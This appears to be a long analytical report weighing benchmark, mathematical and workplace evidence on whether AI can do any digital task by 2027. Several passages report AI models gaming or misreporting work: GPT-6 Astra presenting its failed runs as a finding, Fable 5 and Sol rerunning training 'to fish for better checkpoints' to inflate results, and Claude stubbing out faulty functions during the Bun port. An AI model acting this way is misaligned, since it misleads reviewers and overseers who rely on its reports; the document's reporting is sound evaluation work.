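The index is too strict with AI in one respect, because it has no score for a second freelancer doing the same projects. Another competent professional would surely do worse than the original on some of them, and might score well below 100%. So 41.3% could be closer to an ordinary professional's level than it appears. Paying freelancers to redo a few dozen projects would settle this, and would be more useful for judging the prediction than another model's score.

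Results depend even more on the choice of test than on the choice of freelancer. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment, that experts devised from 44 occupations. Professionals need about seven hours for an average task, and experts compare the AI's work with a person's. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons by February 2026 and tied another 14%. By contrast, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

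GDPval's tasks are easier for AI than a fair sample of digital work would be, because each contains or points to everything the worker needs, and most ask for research and writing, which suit AI well. If they were a fair sample, the professional reading of Musk's prediction would have come true about half a year before he made it. The Remote Labor Index is biased towards work that AI finds harder. Its judges inspect the work in a web browser, so it contains mostly pictures, video, sound and 3D models, and AI has long been weaker at those than at text. The difficulty of typical digital work for AI is probably somewhere between the two.

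### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested models on its employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders scored the results against a list of what they would require of an employee's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested reached the level Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level it expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

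A score of 82% can overstate how much of the job AI has done, because the missing items are often the ones that matter. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. That error would have misled readers even if most of the report had been competent. In the November test, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

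Epoch's result sounds worse for AI than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If every task is removed once AI masters it, only tasks that AI fails will remain. The test also requires near-perfect work, and real employees presumably miss an item now and then.

The test is also limited to a handful of jobs at one small organisation, whose staff both set the standard and have a personal stake in how replaceable they are. Still, Epoch has a strong reason to get the answer right, since it now uses AI for part of its chart-making and would save money by handing over more. It also publishes reports under its own name, so it has much more to lose than a client who looks at a freelancer's video for ten minutes.

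The best average rose from 65% to 82% between the two reports, which appeared about three weeks apart. At that rate, AI may well meet the standard on some of these tasks in 2027.

### Two tests of AI doing AI research

Research that needs no laboratory, such as AI research, is digital work. Epoch's second test was whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people recently invented. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised AI chips. The models, which had no internet access, had to find a new technique that beat a strong existing one for post-training, the last stage of training.

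The human method used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Its inventors had published it too recently for either model to have seen it. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye corrected for this and got 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied.

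Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so this makes a useless method look good. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). A reviewer who trusted the write-ups would have believed that both models had made a discovery.

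Owen and Bye compared AI with a human success. Most ideas in AI research fail, and an ordinary research team with the same computing budget might not have invented anything as good either. The test is therefore an unfair comparison with a typical researcher, although it suits the expert reading, which compares AI with the best. It also covers only one invention, and it is hard to repeat because newer models may have learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out before the write-up was finished, probably had. Astra did better for that reason, but neither model fully matched the original, which is evidence that AI has difficulty both in having an idea and in carrying it out.

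In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions that had no single right method. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

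Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. They were also the people best able to spot a shallow one. The study dates from July, so it doesn't cover the autumn's models. It is useful because it separates writing and running experiments from knowing which experiments would answer the question. Agents that can do only the first can help researchers a great deal but do poor research on their own.

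### Physics calculations and medical diagnosis

AI did much better at theoretical physics when someone else had already chosen the question. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave models 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite final answer, and the tools a physicist would have. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Graders at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found.

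Unlike Epoch, Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI could already solve, because they wanted a realistic picture of physicists' work. The score of 49 out of 50 is therefore less surprising but more informative about everyday calculations. With only 50 problems, the true success rate could be as low as about 89%. No expert took the same test, so the result shows that AI is accurate and cheap, but not by how much it beats the best physicists. The strongest sign that it sometimes beats them is that it found mistakes in experts' solutions.

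The computer marked only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number doesn't prove that the argument behind it is valid, and that evaluators also need to examine the assumptions and look for missing steps. An AI could reach the right number through an unjustified approximation that happens to work in one case and fails in the next. This seems unlikely to explain many of the 49 correct answers, but a physicist who wants to build on a result needs the argument as well.

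Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through the same simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

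These gaps are huge, and the emergency cases show that AI does well on more than medical curiosities. But a generalist with a baffling patient would normally consult a specialist, so the study doesn't compare AI with the best diagnosticians. The physicians also couldn't see or examine the patients. That is fair in a test of digital work, since both sides had the same information, but it probably put the physicians at a greater disadvantage. Microsoft tested its own product, and a repeat by hospitals with specialists in each field would better test the expert reading.

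### Why checking matters so much

The table sets the tests side by side. The percentages have different meanings and can't be compared directly.

| Test | What AI had to produce | How the result was judged | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TheoPhysEval* | The answer to a calculation | Against a known answer | 49 of 50 right |
| Microsoft's study | A diagnosis | Against a known diagnosis | 83%, physicians 36% |
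| GDPval | Mostly office documents | Experts compared it with human work | 60% wins, 14% ties |
| Remote Labor Index | A finished freelance project | Three people compared it with human work | 41.3% wins or ties |
| Epoch's staff work | Graphics, analyses and research plans | Staff applied a rubric | 82% of the standard, no task passed |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An answer to an open research question | The papers' own writers graded it | Both attempts rejected |
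| Epoch's training method | A new way to train a model | Measured improvement | 15% of the human gain |

AI does best on tasks with an answer to check against, and less well when somebody has to judge whether the work is good. Epoch found this pattern in its own tasks, where AI did better at coding and data analysis than at design and planning. The mathematical proofs of 2026 and the hacking tests also fit, since a computer can check a proof and an attacker knows when a break-in has worked.

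Training is one likely cause. Developers improve models by having them attempt a task many times and strengthening whatever led to success. A computer can mark millions of calculations overnight, but there aren't enough experts to mark millions of research plans. Checking also helps during the work, because an agent that notices a mistake can try again. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures on the freelance projects to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture and games, where checking requires looking closely at a scene or playing the game.

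In Owen and Bye's test, Sol and Fable 5 failed even though they had an objective score for each training method. Each measurement used scarce computing time and contained random noise, so the models could try few ideas and could misjudge which ones worked or mislead their readers about them. A physics agent, by contrast, can test and discard a formula in seconds. AI seems to need checks that are reliable and take little computing time, as well as being objective.

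GDPval doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because its tasks have no single right answer, yet AI was already winning most of the comparisons in February. Short written work may be easier for experts to judge on the surface, or models may have learned good professional writing from the many examples in their training data. The need for judgment is therefore not a barrier by itself, and AI has the most trouble when a task also takes many steps and gives no early sign that one was wrong.

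*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology post on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, warns against taking success on narrow, verifiable tasks as a sign that AI will soon automate research. The warning also applies to Musk's prediction, because tests are easiest to build for tasks with easily checked results, and AI learns those tasks fastest. Published scores will therefore make AI look closer to mastering "anything digital" than it is.

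The gap may still close quickly. One new model raised the freelance score from 21.3% to 41.3%, on work that people judge by eye and ear. If models become good critics of their own work, progress on one kind of judgment could carry over to many others. The Center for AI Safety already gets better results from a simple version of this, which pairs worker agents with critic agents.

### Work that no test covers

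The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out tutoring and project management, because they require a client or a team, and back-end programming, because judges can't inspect it in their web browser. It also leaves out improving a website's position in search results, because the effect takes too long to appear. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score could still be worse than people at the excluded work.

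In most tests, AI also gets a complete set of instructions at the start. In a real job, the client often doesn't know what they want until they see a draft, and much of the skill is in asking the right question early. Brand and Burnham add that the tasks leave out the wider business context, such as a company's policies, processes or strategy. They conclude that AI with very high scores would change digital jobs, with people delegating and checking more, but wouldn't replace the people.

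Even a perfect score on all 240 freelance projects would not rule out a failure rate of about one in 80. An AI that failed 1.24% of such projects would still have a 5% chance of passing them all, since 0.9876²⁴⁰ is about 0.05. That failure rate would be low enough for the professional reading, and perhaps for the expert reading if the comparison were with experts. The strict reading allows no failures at all, which 240 projects can't come close to establishing.

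The longest jobs are the hardest to test because some mistakes only show up months later. Examples include keeping a company's accounts for a year or running a large software project from start to finish. A year-long test would have to start by the end of December 2026 to finish by Musk's deadline, and developers will probably have replaced the tested model several times before the test ends.

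## Solved problems of 2026 and the ten-task wager

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved or helped to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. Such a result proves that AI can do something, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds, what it costs or how much human help it needs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem differ widely on these points.

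A wager between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, covers a broader range of abilities. It lists ten tasks, from following a film to making a great scientific discovery, and has the same deadline as Musk's prediction.

### How a computer checks a proof

All three results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the whole proof if one step fails, which rules out the kind of gap that a human referee may overlook in a long argument. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians also build a shared library of finished Lean proofs, so each new proof can start from the old ones.

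Lean might still have checked a slightly different statement from the one mathematicians care about, or the checking program might contain a bug. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) addresses both risks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the new proof established exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) also found, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

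That shows the theorem is true but doesn't explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Explaining a proof to other people is also a digital task, and Lean can't check how well AI does it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A known formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number, and the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 limits how far off that estimate can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

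Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances behind the proof covers about six weeks.

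Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. An earlier attempt gives him some support. Anthropic says that Claude tried in August and failed, producing a smaller result as a by-product. But Claude may have improved by November, so the failure doesn't prove that Alpöge's guidance made the difference. The proof shows that a first-rate mathematician with Claude can do what no mathematician had managed in 167 years, but not that Claude is better than the mathematician at choosing a line of attack.

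Marcus also compares the result to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 and led to little outside chess. His reason is that few other fields have anything like Lean or its library of more than two million lines. That is a good reason to expect slower progress in fields such as contract negotiation. The comparison itself is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes programs and documents.

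The proof was 17 million lines long, which Marcus calls "hardly elegant". Alpöge himself expected that mathematicians would soon simplify it massively.

People tend to hear about the problems AI solves and not the ones it fails at, so a list of feats can make AI look more capable than it is. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis than to most solved problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, points out in Mowshowitz's article that people had named solving it in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI. Few expected a proof so soon, and as recently as July the forecasting platform Metaculus projected one in the 2040s.

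### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponentially many steps, at least 2^(*cn*) for *n* switches, where *c* is some fixed number above zero.

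OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that breaks this limit. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a smaller factor, the number of steps is 2 to a power proportional to *n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*. As *n* grows, log log *n* ÷ √log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the power is eventually less than *cn*, however small *c* is.

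Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules). The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The result overturned an assumption behind many other theorems, but the algorithm won't speed up work on any real computer.

Humans mostly helped explain the result. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand, check and publish it. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

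Anthropic also refuted the hypothesis independently. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that staff then helped with the presentation. Although somebody presumably chose the problem and started the model, this is much better evidence of what AI can do alone than the Riemann proof, and Marcus's point about human guidance does not apply to it. The result is also unlikely to be a fluke, since two companies' models succeeded within weeks of each other.

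### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and the second to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

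OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found it had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

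OpenAI staff steered the agents repeatedly, though none are reported to have supplied the mathematics. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations for fluids without internal friction, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

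The dispute is about whether OpenAI also had outside help. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on these equations with Alpöge, partly using Codex. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster announced their work 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It accepts that the pair came first on one version of the Euler problem. It also says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

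The dispute affects who deserves credit more than it affects Musk's prediction. Even if Buckmaster is right that people supplied the approach, AI turned it into a complete proof in less than four days. In OpenAI's account, the agents had only a rumour and some steering, though even a rumour helps because it suggests that a solution is within reach. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, made with heavy use of AI, in which the fluid blows up without an outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the Riemann proof overshadowed this result the same day.

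### How often AI succeeds, and at what price

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), so it must have tried more than 3,700. The failures would count against Musk's prediction only if they showed people doing better than AI, and they don't, because no mathematician had solved these problems.

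Resolving Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, an average of 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents. Anthropic's model used 14 million to find its 3-SAT algorithm, about as many as a single Navier–Stokes agent. Navier–Stokes took more than 9,000 times as many tokens in total, not counting any failed attempts at 3-SAT.

### The terms of the wager

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Brundage on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%, chance of winning to break even. Both men have pledged to donate their own sums whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

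A panel acceptable to both parties will judge the wager. It has broad discretion and can take months to decide if necessary. It must consider whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, and the post suggests $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if nobody has tried it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

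Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that involve physical action, so their list suits Musk's prediction about digital tasks. They expected ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and experts to manage the next two. The last four test the limits of the most capable people.

| Task | Digital? | How the judges could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Yes | Questions about the plot; humour is partly taste |
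| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Yes | Questions with agreed answers |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Yes | Fact-checking, and taste for "engaging" |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve puzzles in it | Yes | Playing new games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Yes | Looking up the cases; lawyers' opinions of the argument |
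| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request | Yes | Testing, which can't rule out every bug |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books | Mostly; some non-fiction needs research in person | Taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Yes | Taste |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Theory yes, experiments no | Experts' opinions, often years later |
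| 10. Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | 20 successes with 20 papers |

### From films to computer code

The novel (task 2) is probably the easiest. Leading models can take in a whole book at once and answer detailed questions about it. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to do this before 2030. The judges will need books too new to have reviews, and questions about motives and irony as well as plot. A film is harder because AI has to follow pictures, speech and timing together, including pauses that a joke may depend on.

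Obituaries and legal briefs mainly test whether AI makes things up, which Marcus still listed as a weakness in September. AI agents can search for sources, and a simple program can look up every case in a brief, so agents can now avoid citing invented cases, though they may not do so reliably. The briefs also have to be persuasive, but AI's results on GDPval suggest that it can write convincing documents.

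Of the tasks that ordinary adults can do, video games look like the hardest for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that AI still struggles to try out games that run in real time. The wager requires it to learn "almost any" new game quickly, so success at one famous game would prove little.

AI has rewritten programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but engineers supervised that work, and the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do. In the wager, AI works from a description or from conversations with someone who isn't an expert. The Riemann proof suggests one solution. Lean checked millions of lines of AI-written code in that proof without finding an error, and AI could likewise write an ordinary program and a proof that it meets a precise specification. But a shop owner who wants a booking system can't write such a specification, and if AI writes it, the owner can't easily tell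 whether it is right. The wager also requires the program to be "bug-free", which, taken literally, is more than most professional programmers achieve.

### Books, screenplays and discoveries

It may never be clear whether an AI has completed the book and screenplay tasks. The wager requires work of prize-winning calibre but not an actual prize, and well-read judges will recognise recent winners even in a blind comparison. Screenplays are even harder to judge, because most people know great ones only from the finished films, which also reflect the work of actors and a director. Task 7 also requires both fiction and non-fiction, so one brilliant novel isn't enough.

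The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the best candidate for a Nobel-calibre discovery. It overturned an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years, and Claude found the core algorithm without human input. But no Nobel Prize exists for mathematics or computer science, so a strict judge might insist on physics, chemistry or medicine. Fortnow also points out that results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, so researchers may change less of what they believe than "paradigm-shifting" implies. A panel with broad discretion could reasonably decide either way. The Riemann proof is a weaker candidate because Alpöge did too much of the work for it to count as having "little or no human involvement".

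### Turning published proofs into code

The evidence is strongest for task 10. In 2022, Fortnow described having AI fill in and verify the informal proofs in one of his papers as a "dream task" that was still a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he did not imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has also produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the most difficult theorems of the twentieth century.

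Progress took longer in some fields. In the Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explains that it is very complicated to prove in Lean that a computer can carry out a few simple operations quickly, a step so obvious that he had not mentioned it on paper. Before he had published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of the kind of theorem he was discussing, and he suggested that readers might ignore the whole post.

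There has been no test on papers that the AI's developers did not choose. Marcus and Brundage made the task easier by limiting it to papers that rely only on results in Lean's library or close to it, but the AI must still convert all 20. An AI that can convert 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of converting all 20 (0.95²⁰). Some published proofs also contain mistakes, which the AI would have to fix before converting them.

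### Was the number "approximately zero"?

Marcus wrote on 2 September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That was defensible if he meant tasks that someone had demonstrated in full, as the wager describes them. But the judges have to decide what is feasible, and by that standard his count was already too low. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had guided a model to a complete Lean version of a difficult new result, which ran to 1.2 million lines and took three weeks. The wager's novel-reading task was probably feasible too.

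Marcus's count was soon outdated. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof six days later, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed in October. By December, the count was well above zero but well short of eight. Tasks 2 and 10 were probably within AI's reach, and task 9 was arguable. Tasks 1, 3 and 5 seemed close, but their status depends on how reliable the panel wants AI to be.

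*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

Brundage can still win if AI fails at two of the ten tasks, but not if it fails at three. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI has to succeed at everything else, including the video games, the bug-free code and the Nobel-calibre discovery. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 17%. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have improved his position, but Marcus still looks more likely to win, mainly because AI has to succeed at so many different tasks.

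### Why a win would still fall short of the strict reading

If Brundage won with exactly eight tasks and AI failed at novels and screenplays, the best novelists would still be better than AI at a digital task, which is enough to refute the strict reading. The expert reading would also fail, because a whole profession would still match or outperform AI.

Success on all ten tasks would not establish the strict reading of Musk's prediction. Following a film as well as an ordinary adult is not superhuman, and a book of Pulitzer calibre only equals the best human work. The ten tasks are also a tiny sample of digital work and include no accounting, teaching, animation or management. The wager also allows ten weeks of human effort on each task, which could conceal a good deal of human help.

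A loss for Brundage would be more informative, because he loses if AI fails at three or more of the tasks. Each failure would be a counterexample to Musk's "anything", unless people can't do that task either, as may be true of bug-free code.

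## What AI does in everyday digital work

Everyday work involves unclear requests, old software and people who don't notice AI's mistakes, all of which most tests leave out. Evidence from workplaces is less tidy than test results, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI. By late 2026, AI was doing most of the programming at one leading laboratory, but chatbots still gave wrong answers to simple questions about voting.

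### Who writes the code at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff and models contributed in September 2026. Anthropic measured this itself and published it in the filing for its planned stock market listing, as Infobae reported in October. The figure covers the company's code in general, not just the code behind Claude, so the headline of French trade publication LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) is slightly misleading. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so the number deserves more trust than a claim on X. The share has risen since earlier in the year, when The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

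The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it does. Infobae reported that each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in August, Anthropic said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

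The two statements are compatible because writing code is only part of the job. If it took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the researcher would still have the other 60% to do and would work about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6), however much code AI produced. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this reason in October 2025 for guessing that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive.

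Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing AI and reviewing its work, and the company's customers work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

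That division doesn't prove that Claude is bad at planning, since even a superhuman programmer would have to be told what the customer wants. The same study also found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This is stronger evidence that human expertise was still adding something, at least with the models of last spring.

### The port of Bun

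In May 2026, one engineer used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming languages Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines and kept having memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler catches before a program can run. Bun's creator describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing up to about 1,300 lines a minute. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. If so, he did roughly 60 times as much per working day as they would have. However, no team did the work that way for comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

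He did much more than type one request:

| Stage | What Claude did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Wrote the translation rules down and worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory | Chose a line-by-line translation and spent about three hours discussing the rules |
| Translating | Converted 1,448 files | Tried three files first, then banned commands with which the copies were disrupting each other's work |
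| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | Added a review rule after Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty ones |
| Testing | Repaired the code until every test passed | Checked that the tests were really running |
| Merging | Reviewed the changes | Read much of the code and decided to accept it |

Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The whole job took 690 million output tokens for a final change of about a million lines, or nearly 700 tokens a line. A line of code is perhaps a dozen tokens long, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, reviews and repairs.

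The port suited AI unusually well because Bun came with a set of tests that makes more than a million separate checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions, and Claude could find out at any time what was still broken. Few programs have tests that thorough, and some digital work, such as writing a marketing plan, has none.

Even so, 19 known faults got through, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust dropped it from the finished program, including a step that the program needed. The version for developers still worked. The new Bun also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs that his own copy of Claude Code was already running on the new Bun, which suggests that Anthropic trusts the result enough to ship it to customers.

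No person or team could have done this port in 11 days, so the speed was superhuman. The quality seems about what a good team would have achieved, and Sumner had to step in several times to keep the work on course. On the professional reading of Musk's prediction, the port is a clear success for AI with a supervisor. It is weaker evidence for the expert reading, because Sumner, the supervisor, was one of the best people in the world at this task.

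### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate, published in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is based on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work that Claude "led".

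Using Claude to judge how much Claude did is an obvious weakness. In the tests by Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, models rated the quality of AI's work too generously, though a model may be more reliable at telling who took the lead. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant bias couldn't explain such a steep rise, so the trend is more believable than the 26%.

Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean having a quarter of the good ideas. The Next Web describes an internal experiment that comes closer to measuring judgment. The experiment compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article first describes the score as how often Claude picked a better step than the human, then in the next sentence as how often it matched the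 human's judgment, which would be much less impressive.

Outsiders can't check any of these numbers yet. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. Those evaluators could have people rate a sample of the same work and check whether the result is also about 26%.

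### Scientists with too many hypotheses

Researchers outside the AI companies report smaller gains. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about 16% of a 45-hour week. Nearly half used it every day, though hardly any of the scientists had it four years earlier.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and it is hard to know how long a task would have taken without AI. Google, which sells AI, and its lab Google DeepMind ran the study with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

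About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the later stages, such as testing and checking, become the bottleneck.

How much this counts against Musk depends on what is holding up the hypotheses. If they need laboratory tests, the delay is in physical work, which he excluded. If someone still has to check an analysis or decide which of fifty ideas to fund, the delay is in digital work that AI isn't yet doing well enough. The survey's averages mix the two kinds of delay.

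### Wrong answers before the midterms

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. At the overall rate of 14%, a voter who asks five such questions has a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong or outdated answer, if errors are independent (1 − 0.86⁵).

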